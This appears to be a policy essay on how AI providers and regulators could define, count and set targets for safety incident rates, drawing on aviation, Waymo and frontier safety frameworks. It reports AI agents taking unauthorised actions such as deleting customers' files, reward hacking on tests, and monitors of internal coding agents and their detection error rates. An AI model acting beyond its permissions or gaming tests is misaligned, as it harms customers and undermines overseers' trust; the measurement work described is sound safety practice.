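Companies adopt the documents that standards bodies write voluntarily, unless a law or contract requires them to. Standards bodies could define a serious incident and how to calculate its rate, which would make different providers' figures comparable.

Standards bodies are less ready to say how high the rate may be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems. It also finds no stable scientific consensus to draw on, because the technology changes so fast. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, lets each organisation decide how much risk it will take. A committee that includes the companies concerned will find it easier to agree on that kind of procedure than on a limit some of them would exceed.

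European law gives standards a bigger role. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they meet their legal duties until a European standard covers those duties. If that standard contained a number, the Commission would give it significant weight, though a company could still try to show that it complied in some other way.

### Insurers

An insurer can set a number by contract. It could offer the invented provider a lower premium if serious incidents stayed under 6 a month, and refuse to renew the policy if they passed 12. It could make cover conditional on seeing the incident records. Unlike most of the other candidates, it loses money if it gets the number wrong.

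A provider can go without insurance, since neither the three state laws nor the AI Act requires it. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer also loses the same amount from a $500 million incident as from a $50 billion one. It therefore has good reason to estimate the rate of moderate losses, but much less reason to consider catastrophes. It may also ignore harms that lead to no claims, such as bad advice that a customer never traces back to the agent.

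### An international body

AI has no equivalent of ICAO. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it assesses evidence and cannot make rules. A new body with the power to make rules would need a treaty, or at least an agreement between the few countries where the leading providers are based.

ICAO does little of the limit-setting that some people want an international body to do for AI. It leaves the values to states and contributes common terms, opt-out notices and audits. An international AI body could do the same without agreeing on a single rate, and governments would be much more likely to accept it than a body that set limits. National authorities would still have to make the hard decision of which values to set, and most do not yet have the power to do so.

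### Splitting the job for an AI provider

The table gives a rough judgement of how each candidate stands today.

| Candidate | Access to data | Independence | Expertise | Legitimacy | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Complete | None | High | Low | Only over itself |
| EU AI Office | On request | High | Fairly high | High in the EU | Fines and restrictions, through the Commission |
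| New York's new office | Frameworks and some incidents | High | Still to be built | High in one state | Rules and fines |
| Illinois auditors | Good, from 2028 | Moderate, since the developer hires them | Varies | Moderate | None, but the attorney general can act |
| Government institutes | By agreement | Fairly high | High | Fairly high | None |
| Standards bodies | Little | Mixed | High on methods | Moderate | None without a law or contract |
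| Insurers | By contract | Moderate | High on losses, low on AI | Low | Price and refusal of cover |
| International body | None yet | Depends on its design | None yet | Potentially high | None yet |

AI providers have the data and the expertise, while public authorities have the independence and the right to decide on the public's behalf. The position in aviation is roughly the same, and its division of work makes sense for AI too. The provider should propose its indicators and targets and show how it arrived at them. A public authority should have the power to send them back, with reasons, before the period they cover begins. Government institutes could advise that authority, and standards bodies could supply the definitions.

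The authority should usually reject bad numbers rather than set its own. To choose the right rate for unauthorised actions, it would need to know a provider's systems very well, and it would have to revise the figure with every new model. Spotting a poor proposal is much easier. If the invented provider has 8 serious incidents a month and proposes a target of fewer than 10, an official can object without any special knowledge of AI.

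The exception is harm too large for any company to compensate for. Customers can leave a provider if they dislike its record on lost files, but the people a catastrophe would hurt may never have been its customers and have no say in how much risk it takes. A government therefore has a strong claim to set the limit on such harm itself, though none of the laws above sets a numerical one.

In Europe, the AI Office could begin dividing the work this way now for systemic risks, by asking providers to include incident rates and targets in the justifications they must already give it. In New York, the new office could use its first rules to require the rates in a common format. It could then see which provider had the weakest target, even if it never gained the power to reject one.

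The invented provider does not have to wait for either. It can give its incident records and proposed targets to an outside reviewer, such as a government institute or the auditor it would need in Illinois anyway. It can also agree beforehand that the reviewer may publish its opinion. The provider would still set the targets, but if it proposed a target of fewer than 10 serious incidents a month and the reviewer thought it could manage 6, customers would learn of the disagreement before the year started.

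## Choosing what to count and what to divide it by

A provider and its reviewer need to agree on what a serious incident is before they can debate whether the target should be 6 or 10 a month. The provider should first name the harm, then define the event, then choose the exposure, and finally decide who collects the figures and how often.

### Starting from the harm

An AI provider can most easily count what its systems already log, such as refused requests and error messages. *Measuring Safety Performance* (2013), a guide for aviation companies, warns that a company looking for things it can measure will end up with obvious indicators rather than useful ones. Refusals might double because more people asked for something dangerous, or because the model began refusing harmless requests. Either way, the provider would not learn from the count how many people were harmed.

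It is better to start by listing who could be harmed and how. Many published lists of AI harms can help with this, but Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. For the invented provider, the main harm is the loss of important data or money. Counting serious incidents measures this harm directly, and counting unauthorised actions might give early warning of it.

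The provider has to check that they do. According to the 2013 guide, a minor event counts as a precursor only if the factors that cause it also affect the probability of the accident. The provider can trace each of its roughly 96 serious incidents a year back to how it began. If 70 of them began with an unauthorised action, unauthorised actions account for most of the harm, and about one in 340 leads to a serious incident. If only 10 did, most of the harm comes from somewhere else, perhaps from agents that followed badly worded instructions exactly, and halving unauthorised actions would do little to reduce the harm to customers.

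### Defining the event

"An action nobody has permitted" is too vague a definition of an unauthorised action for someone who has to classify real cases. Suppose a customer asks an agent to "clean up" a folder, and the agent deletes an old backup in it. Another agent tries to delete a backup elsewhere, but the software blocks the attempt. A third deletes 400 files in one task.

The provider needs a rule for each case. It could count any task in which an agent changes, sends, deletes or buys something outside what the customer's instructions and settings allow. It could count blocked attempts separately, and count a task once however many files the agent deleted. Other rules would also work, but the provider has to keep using the same ones. If one reviewer counts blocked attempts and her successor does not, the rate will fall even though the agents haven't changed.

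To test a definition, two reviewers can classify the same cases without seeing each other's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar check, in which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's responses in serious mental health situations and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If half the responses were undesirable, two reviewers guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 75% is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

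The provider should also run its test on difficult cases. Only 100 tasks in a million involve an unauthorised action, so two reviewers could agree on almost every task in a random sample even if they disagreed about what counts as unauthorised. A set of 200 borderline tasks would be much more informative, and the provider could keep rewriting the definition until its reviewers agreed on about nine in ten of them.

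The definition of a serious incident also needs a threshold, such as a loss of more than $10,000 or of important data that the customer can't restore within a day. Each incident needs a date too, and the provider could assign it to the month in which it happened. A customer may take weeks to notice that a file is missing, so the latest month will usually look better than it was. The provider could therefore treat each month's figure as provisional for 60 days.

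### Choosing the exposure

ICAO uses altitude busts, in which an aircraft departs from its assigned altitude, to show why a count can mislead. In its example, air traffic controllers record three in July and six in August, when there are twice as many aircraft movements. The increase looks like a serious decline in safety, but the rate per movement is unchanged because traffic also doubled. ICAO mistakenly concludes that the rate fell.

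Aircraft movements are a fairly obvious unit for air traffic control. An AI provider could divide its count by users, conversations, tasks, the hours its agents spend working, or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The choice can determine whether safety seems to improve. Suppose a provider grows over a year, its customers start giving agents longer jobs, and unauthorised actions rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a month.

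| Exposure | Monthly amount at first | A year later | Unauthorised actions at first | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400,000 | 600,000 | 5 per thousand | 5 per thousand |
| Conversations | 10 million | 12 million | 200 per million | 250 per million |
| Tasks | 20 million | 25 million | 100 per million | 120 per million |
| Agent hours | 5 million | 10 million | 400 per million | 300 per million |
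| Tokens | 10 trillion | 30 trillion | 0.2 per billion | 0.1 per billion |

The failure rate of a group of AI agents can rise by 20% per task, fall by 25% per hour and halve per token over the same period, even if the agents are exactly as reliable as before. Suppose short tasks take 6 minutes and fail 80 times in a million, while long tasks take just over three hours and fail 480 times in a million. At first one task in 20 is long, and a year later one in 10 is. That change alone raises the rate from 100 to 120 failures per million tasks. It also lowers the rate per hour, because a long task is six times as likely to fail as a short one but lasts about 30 times as long.

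The number of tasks is probably the best main measure of exposure for this provider. A task has a beginning and an end, and customers decide task by task whether to use an agent. But the provider should publish separate rates for short and long tasks, so that a change in the mix of work does not look like a change in safety.

A rate per user comes closest to a customer's chance of trouble, though it also depends on how much each customer uses the agents. Conversations suit a chatbot, which often has no distinct task to complete. Hours are awkward because a faster agent that made the same mistakes would have a worse rate. Tokens are the worst choice because a provider could improve its rate just by making its agents wordier. In the example, the provider also switched to a model that writes 50% more tokens for the same work, which by itself cut the token rate by a third.

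### Who collects the figures, and how often

ICAO lists six things that the definition of an indicator should contain. The provider's entry for unauthorised actions could look like this:

| Required content | Entry for unauthorised actions |
|---|---|
| What the indicator measures | Tasks in which an agent changes, sends, deletes or buys something without permission |
| Its purpose and audience | Early warning of serious incidents, for the head of safety |
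| Units and calculation | Events per million tasks, separately for short and long tasks, with a correction for detection errors |
| Who is responsible | Monitoring staff collect, trained reviewers validate, the head of safety monitors and reports, product managers act |
| Where the data come from | Automated flags on all tasks, then human review of a sample |
| How often | Continuous collection, weekly analysis, monthly report |

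How often to calculate a figure depends on how many events there are. The provider has about 460 unauthorised actions a week, enough for a weekly figure to be useful. It has only about two serious incidents a week, so a weekly figure for those would vary mostly by chance, and a monthly or quarterly one makes more sense.

The source of the data matters too. ICAO warns of "reporting bias", in which people report less after a change in working practices until they accept the change, or report more after a change in the rules that protect people who report. The provider learns of many serious incidents from its customers, so if it added a one-click button for reporting problems, the monthly count might rise from 8 to 12 because it was hearing about incidents it used to miss. It should mark the date of the change on its graphs. Staff may also have reasons to misreport on purpose, and the provider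 needs separate checks for that.

### Rates that AI companies have published

OpenAI's 2025 post also contains some of the clearest rates from real use. The company estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress or unhealthy attachment.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
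| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Raicu notes in *About chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, and 0.07% of that is about 560,000 people a week. The same signs appear in only 0.01% of messages. The share of users is higher because a single message is enough to count someone for the week, and a monthly share would probably be higher still.

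The two suicide figures measure slightly different things. The share of users covers conversations with explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Adding the rows together would count some people more than once.

These rates describe the users' condition rather than ChatGPT's mistakes. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% for the first two groups and by about 80% for the third, but it did not give the rate in ordinary use before or after the update. In its published tests, the new model met OpenAI's standards in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail them, and warned that the error rates were not representative of ordinary use.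 An outsider therefore can't work out how many of the 560,000 people received a bad answer.

Several newer disclosures leave out part of the calculation. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement over possible violence in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no number of users or conversations to divide by (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The count also depends on the company's own decisions, and would rise if its staff became quicker to call the police. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not listed the metrics it will contain.

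OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. Reports like these can help other developers understand how a failure happened, but these six cases do not give a rate because they come without a measure of exposure, such as how much the models were used.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. The agents had done "tens of millions" of runs. That works out to about 50 alerts per million runs if there were 20 million runs, but only about 12 if there were 80 million. OpenAI must know the exact number and could easily have published it.

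Test rates are more precise, but they are divided by test runs instead of customers' tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0% for "reward hacking", or cheating to complete a task. This is 80,000 per million runs, but it isn't comparable with the invented provider's 100 per million tasks, because it is an average over 25 scenarios that researchers wrote, and customers may rarely ask for anything similar. Such figures are better for comparing models, since each model is tested on the same scenarios.

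*AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in mental distress. Transluce based them on anonymised patterns from a week of real chats at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which should make the simulated users more realistic. But every simulated user is in distress, so the tests measure how well a model responds, and the companies still need real traffic to find out how often users are in distress. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring of real use and adversarial audits, which seems sensible given how much each leaves out.

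### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Nobody can read 20 million tasks a month, so providers mostly find events with classifiers, programs that sort tasks or conversations into harmful and harmless. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers for its internal agents, from probes of a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Every classifier misses some events and flags some harmless tasks or conversations, so the number of flags is not an accurate count of events.

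Suppose the invented provider's classifier catches 80% of unauthorised actions and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless tasks. In a million tasks, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless task | 100 | 999,800 | 999,900 |
| Total | 180 | 999,820 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier reports 180 events per million tasks when the true rate is 100. It is right about 99.99% of harmless tasks, but more than half of its flags (56%) are wrong because there are so many harmless tasks that even a tiny share of them outnumbers the real events it catches. OpenAI compares its detection of rare conversations to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which is also the rate here.

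If the provider knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

true rate = (flag rate − false flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false flag rate)

In this case, the estimated true rate is (0.00018 − 0.0001) ÷ (0.8 − 0.0001), or 100 per million. This result depends heavily on the false flag rate, assumed here to be 0.01%. The same 180 flags would mean a true rate of 75 per million if the false flag rate were 0.012%, or 125 per million if it were 0.008%.

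The provider can avoid this problem by having people review a sample of the roughly 3,600 flags it gets each month. If reviewers check a random 400 and find that 44% are real, the rate of confirmed events is about 80 per million, give or take 9. Dividing by the catch rate of 80% gives 100 per million again, and the provider no longer needs to know the false flag rate.

The catch rate is harder to measure, because the missed events are among the tasks that nobody flagged. Only about 20 in a million of those tasks contain an unauthorised action, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 to find one. Running the classifier on events the provider already knows about is more practical. If it catches 160 out of 200, the catch rate is about 80%, with a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points. OpenAI tests its monitoring in a similar way, on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also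 audits current internal traffic.

But planted events may be easier to spot than real ones. If the classifier caught only 60% of real unauthorised actions, the true rate would be 133 per million. As a rough check, the provider can take the unauthorised actions that customers reported independently and count how many the classifier had already flagged.

A correction doesn't help with tasks that the classifier never checks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapons classifiers were off. A lack of flags in those exchanges is no evidence that they were harmless. If a quarter of the invented provider's tasks bypassed its classifier and the provider still divided by all 20 million, its raw rate would fall from 180 to 135 per million. The provider should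 divide only by the tasks that the classifier checked, and publish their share of the total.

### When a better detector makes the product look worse

Now suppose the provider improves its agents, so that unauthorised actions fall from 100 to 90 per million tasks. In the same month, it installs a classifier that catches 95% of them instead of 80%. Reviewers will confirm about 86 events per million tasks (0.95 × 90), up from 80. The confirmed rate has risen by 7% even though the agents take 10% fewer unauthorised actions. A manager whose bonus depended on keeping the confirmed rate low would have been better off with the old classifier.

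The raw rate can also fall with no change in the agents. If the new classifier caught the same 80% of events but made half as many false flags, the rate would drop from 180 to 130 per million. Halving the true rate from 100 to 50, by contrast, would only lower the flags from 180 to 140, a fall of 22%. SM ICG advises regulators to ask whether an indicator is sensitive to changes in what it measures, and the raw flag rate responds only weakly.

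The provider can fix this by running both classifiers on the same tasks for about a month. If the old one finds 80 real events per million and the new one finds 95, the provider can multiply its old confirmed rates by 95/80. Its earlier 80 becomes 95, and the new figure of about 86 correctly appears as a 10% improvement. OpenAI warned in its 2025 post that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools would change. Such an overlap would let readers compare the measurements at least roughly.

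### A short set for the invented provider

A few indicators are enough to start with. ICAO advises organisations to choose a number their staff can manage, and the invented provider could use five.

| Indicator | Type | Divided by | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Lagging | Million tasks | Monthly, final after 60 days |
| Unauthorised actions, after review and correction | Precursor | Million tasks, short and long separately | Weekly |
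| Bad advice | Lagging | Tasks in a random sample of 2,000 | Monthly |
| New agent tools that pass a safety review before launch | Leading | All new tools launched | Quarterly |
| Known unauthorised actions that the classifier catches | Check on the data | All known actions in the test | Monthly, and at every change of classifier |

Bad advice is probably common enough for reviewers to find without a classifier. If 2% of tasks contain it, reviewers will see about 40 cases in a sample of 2,000 tasks and can estimate the rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The table omits catastrophes because they need another method.

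The leading indicator covers new tools because a tool such as one for making payments gives an agent a new way to lose a customer's money. The indicator may soon stop being useful, because managers learn nothing from it if every tool passes its review before launch, quarter after quarter. ICAO suggests that organisations reconsider indicators that always show 0% or 100%. The provider could then replace it with one that is harder to score well on, such as the share of serious incidents whose cause it fixed within 30 days.

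## Setting the target

A provider can base a target on its own past record, on how much harm it is willing to tolerate, or on the record of someone doing similar work. Airlines and their regulators mostly start from the past record, and aircraft designers start from tolerable harm. Companies that run driverless cars compare them with human drivers. AI developers mostly don't use any of these methods.

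### Improving on the baseline

In ICAO's runway example, the organisation plans to halve its 2018 excursion rate in four years, which means reducing it by an average of 12.5 excursions per million movements each year.

| Year | Excursions per million movements | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 (baseline) | |
| 2019 | Below 78 | 22% |
| 2020 | Below 64 | 18% |
| 2021 | Below 55 | 14% |
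| 2022 | 50 (objective) | 9% |

ICAO also describes these targets as a cut of about 12% each year, which is only true if every cut is a percentage of the 2018 rate. If each cut were 12% of the previous year's rate, the rate would be 60 in 2022, and halving it by then would take cuts of 16% a year. Anyone who copies the method should state which year's rate the percentage refers to.

According to ICAO, an organisation setting targets should consider the current risk, how much risk is tolerable, what people expect of the sector and what it can realistically achieve. It can also look at the results of similar organisations. The example does not explain why 100 excursions are too many or why 50 would be few enough, and past rates alone cannot justify either number.

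An organisation can start with a general objective, such as fewer incidents, watch the indicator until a trend emerges, and then pick a reasonable improvement as its target, commonly 5% a year. In the worked example that Teo used in 2015, a country's airlines had 102 reportable incidents in about 631,000 flight hours, or 0.16 per thousand hours. The target for the next year was 5% lower, which rounds to 0.15. With the same number of flight hours, meeting it would mean about five fewer incidents.

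### Whether anyone could see a 5% cut

The invented provider has 96 serious incidents a year, nearly as many as the airlines in that example. A 5% cut would leave about 91. If incidents arise independently and the workload stays the same, the yearly count will typically differ from its true average by about 10 (the square root of 96), which is twice the planned cut.

The provider would have 91 or fewer incidents in about a third of years even if it did nothing. If it cut the risk by 5%, it would still miss the target in almost half of years.

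Statisticians usually accept that a rate has changed only if chance alone would produce such a large difference, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. This is a two-sided test at the 5% level. They also usually want 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real change four times out of five. For two periods of equal workload, the number of incidents needed in the first period is approximately:

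incidents needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 − cut) ÷ cut²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The cut is entered as a fraction, so a 5% cut is 0.05. The result is 7.84 × 1.95 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,100 incidents. The provider would need 64 years to record that many, and then another 64 years of data at the lower rate.

Unauthorised actions are much more common. The provider's classifier catches about 1,600 of them a month, if reviewers check every flag.

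| True cut | Events needed in the first period | Time for serious incidents | Time for unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,100 | 64 years | 4 months |
| 10% | 1,490 | 15.5 years | 4 weeks |
| 25% | 220 | 2.3 years | 4 days |
| 50% | 47 | 6 months | 1 day |

The last column depends on how many flags the provider pays to have reviewed. If its reviewers check only 400 flags a month, detecting a 5% cut takes about 21 months in each period instead of 4, because the sample adds uncertainty.

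The provider can reliably detect only a cut of about 37% or more, from 96 to about 61, by comparing one year's serious incidents with the next year's. Cuts of 5% a year would take nine years to reach that total. A regulator could detect the change sooner by pooling data, as ICAO suggests for rare and severe events. Ten providers of this size would together have 6,100 serious incidents in a little over six years.

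ICAO's example has a milder form of the same problem. If the organisation has exactly a million movements a year, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the planned first-year fall, from 100 to 78, about one time in ten. It would almost never produce a gap as large as the planned four-year fall, from 100 to 50, so the organisation could be much more confident that the four-year fall reflected a real improvement.

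A 5% target can still help managers plan their budgets. But a fall in serious incidents from 96 to 91 should not earn anyone a bonus or support a public claim that a product has become safer. The provider should aim for a large cut in serious incidents and keep small yearly targets for unauthorised actions, which are common enough to measure.

### Working down from a tolerable risk

An operation can meet an improvement target and still be far too dangerous. Aircraft designers therefore start from the risk that regulators will tolerate. Under European and American rules for large aircraft, a failure that would have catastrophic results must be "extremely improbable", defined in the official guidance as a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe.

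According to the European guidance, the number is based on historical accident rates. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, so they limited serious accidents from system failures to one per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours.

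So the figure combines an accident record, a judgement about what was tolerable, and an assumption that the guidance describes as arbitrary. Engineers can still use it because they have measured the failure rates of many components. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give a similar limit as an example, one death per ten million hours of operation. This limit is based on EU road accident data, so it reflects average traffic, including drunk and tired drivers. Where data exist, manufacturers must also consider how well competent and careful drivers perform and what current technology can achieve, which should lead to a stricter limit. They may choose a different measure, such as injuries or collisions, if they can justify it.

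The limit for aircraft is a hundred times lower than the limit for cars, but it covers only one type of failure, while the limit for cars covers deaths from every cause. Added up over the 100 assumed types of failure, the aircraft limit is also one in ten million per hour, although a single aircraft catastrophe can kill hundreds of people.

The invented provider could derive its target in the same way. It has 400,000 customers and 96 serious incidents a year, so if each incident affects a different customer, a customer's yearly risk is about 1 in 4,200. Suppose the provider and its outside reviewer decide that this risk should be no higher than 1 in 10,000, which allows at most 40 serious incidents a year.

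The provider can then work out a target for unauthorised actions. If these actions start 70 of the 96 incidents and that share stays the same, they can account for 29 of the 40 incidents allowed. If about one in 340 unauthorised actions still leads to an incident, the target is about 10,000 unauthorised actions a year, or 42 per million tasks, compared with 100 now.

The provider still has to decide how quickly to reach its target, and it can use ICAO's method of setting milestones. It could aim for fewer than 72 serious incidents in the first year, 52 in the second and 40 in the third. If its engineers said that 40 was impossible, it would have to restrict what its agents can do, perhaps by taking away their access to payments, or admit that it was accepting a higher risk than it had called tolerable. With an improvement target, it could pick an easier number instead.

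The weak point is the choice of 1 in 10,000, which is a value judgement. The figure also covers only customers, although some of the people harmed are outsiders who never agreed to any risk. The tolerable rate for catastrophes would be far lower, and showing that a system meets it is a separate, harder problem.

### Comparing with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crash rates with those of people driving in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

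| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row means that Waymo had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, when human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, even with so few crashes. As Waymo points out, a bigger difference becomes statistically significant sooner. We can therefore draw a firm conclusion about Waymo from 3 crashes, while the invented provider can learn almost nothing about a 5% cut from 96 incidents.

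Much of the work is in making the comparison fair. Waymo counts the crashes that it must report to the federal road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about a third of these crashes go unreported to the police, but it doesn't make this correction for serious injuries.

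Waymo also has to count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. The average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by the total miles people drive, and comparing the result with the rate for a single company's cars, would make those cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

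Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. They first removed minor scrapes and duplicate reports, and judged that people would probably have told the police about only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The overall difference was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

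The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own 82%, which is reassuring even though the periods differ. But Waymo could claim 68%, 81% or 95% fewer crashes, depending on how serious a crash must be to count. A company using a reference should choose which outcome to measure before it sees the results.

IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish how many miles they drive. Its full study, *Rise of the machines*, also warns that reading crash descriptions will become unsustainable as the number of driverless cars grows.

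Even a good comparison does not show whether the cars are safe enough. The human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver's crash rate. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of alert, sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether software is ready for the road, and uses the crash comparison afterwards as a check.

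An AI provider would have more trouble getting a human reference, because the police don't record what office workers do without permission. The invented provider could pay people to do the same tasks as its agents. But if those people took unauthorised actions as often as the agents do, it would have to pay for 100,000 tasks to find about 10 such actions. Bad advice is easier to compare, because it is common enough to show up in a sample of 2,000 tasks.

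### Comparing with other models

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, uses other AI models as the reference. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests how chatbots respond to thousands of hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons compares how often a chatbot's responses violate its standard with the rate for a reference system, which it built from the results of small, openly available models that had done relatively well.

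| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Only the top grade requires MLCommons to decide how many violating responses are acceptable. The other grades compare a system with a reference system, so a chatbot's grade can change when the reference does. Suppose the reference gives violating responses 2% of the time and a chatbot does so 0.9% of the time. The chatbot is graded "very good", but if MLCommons later adopts a better reference with a rate of 1%, the same chatbot is only "good".

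That is useful if the reference keeps getting better, because companies have to improve to keep their grades. If the reference is poor, a poor product can still get a good grade. The invented provider could use such a grade to compare its models with its competitors', but it would still need a target for how its agents perform in real use.

### What AI developers' frameworks contain

Most frontier safety frameworks set capability thresholds but do not state what probability of harm the developer would accept. In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI rated 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have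 scored 54%.

These scores are for documents rather than behaviour, so a company that manages risk carefully but writes little about it scores badly. The criteria are also deliberately demanding for a young industry. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its score is for an older version.

Some developers describe in detail the harm they want to prevent, but Stelling and colleagues found none that combined the harm's severity with a probability. This finding matters most for setting targets, and it is harder to dispute.

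| Developer | Harm described in the framework | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |
| Meta | Specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Not stated |
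| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Not stated |

OpenAI's definition makes clear which disasters it covers, but not whether a 1 in 100 chance of one would be enough to stop a release or whether the chance would have to be 1 in 10.

The capability thresholds are also mostly stated in words rather than numbers. A typical one is crossed when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, and two competent testers could easily disagree about what is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is more precise. It is crossed when a model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months.

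The raters also looked for numerical targets for safeguards, such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) below 1%, and found almost none. This is surprising, because developers already test their safeguards and could set targets for these tests without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both had clauses that let the companies take competitors' practices into account. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another company developed an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. If every developer reasons this way, safeguards can weaken across the industry without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable, even if the reasoning is correct for a single company.

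### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024) propose a way to connect risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly limits the acceptable level of risk. For example, it might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may increase the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

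Suppose the invented provider decides that its agents may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability that someone shuts down a power grid. It estimates that 50 groups a year would try to use its agents to attack a grid and that its safeguards would stop 90% of them, leaving five groups. It then tests how much of a simulated five-step attack an agent can carry out alone and asks experts how much that ability would help a real attacker.

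| Steps the agent completes | Added chance of success per attempt | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Five | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

The risk stays within the limit if an agent completes four steps, but goes far over it if the agent completes all five. The provider could make five steps its capability threshold and commit to better safeguards before any agent reaches it. Testers would then only have to count the steps an agent completes, without estimating the risk again for every model. To bring the added risk from an agent that completes all five steps back to 1 in 20,000, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of the groups instead of 90%.

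### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

Every figure in that example is made up, and a real provider's figures might not be much more reliable. Nobody knows how many groups would attempt such an attack, and there are too few past attacks to show how much an AI agent would help. If completing four steps really added 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the provider would be running a yearly risk of 1 in 200 while believing it was within its limit.

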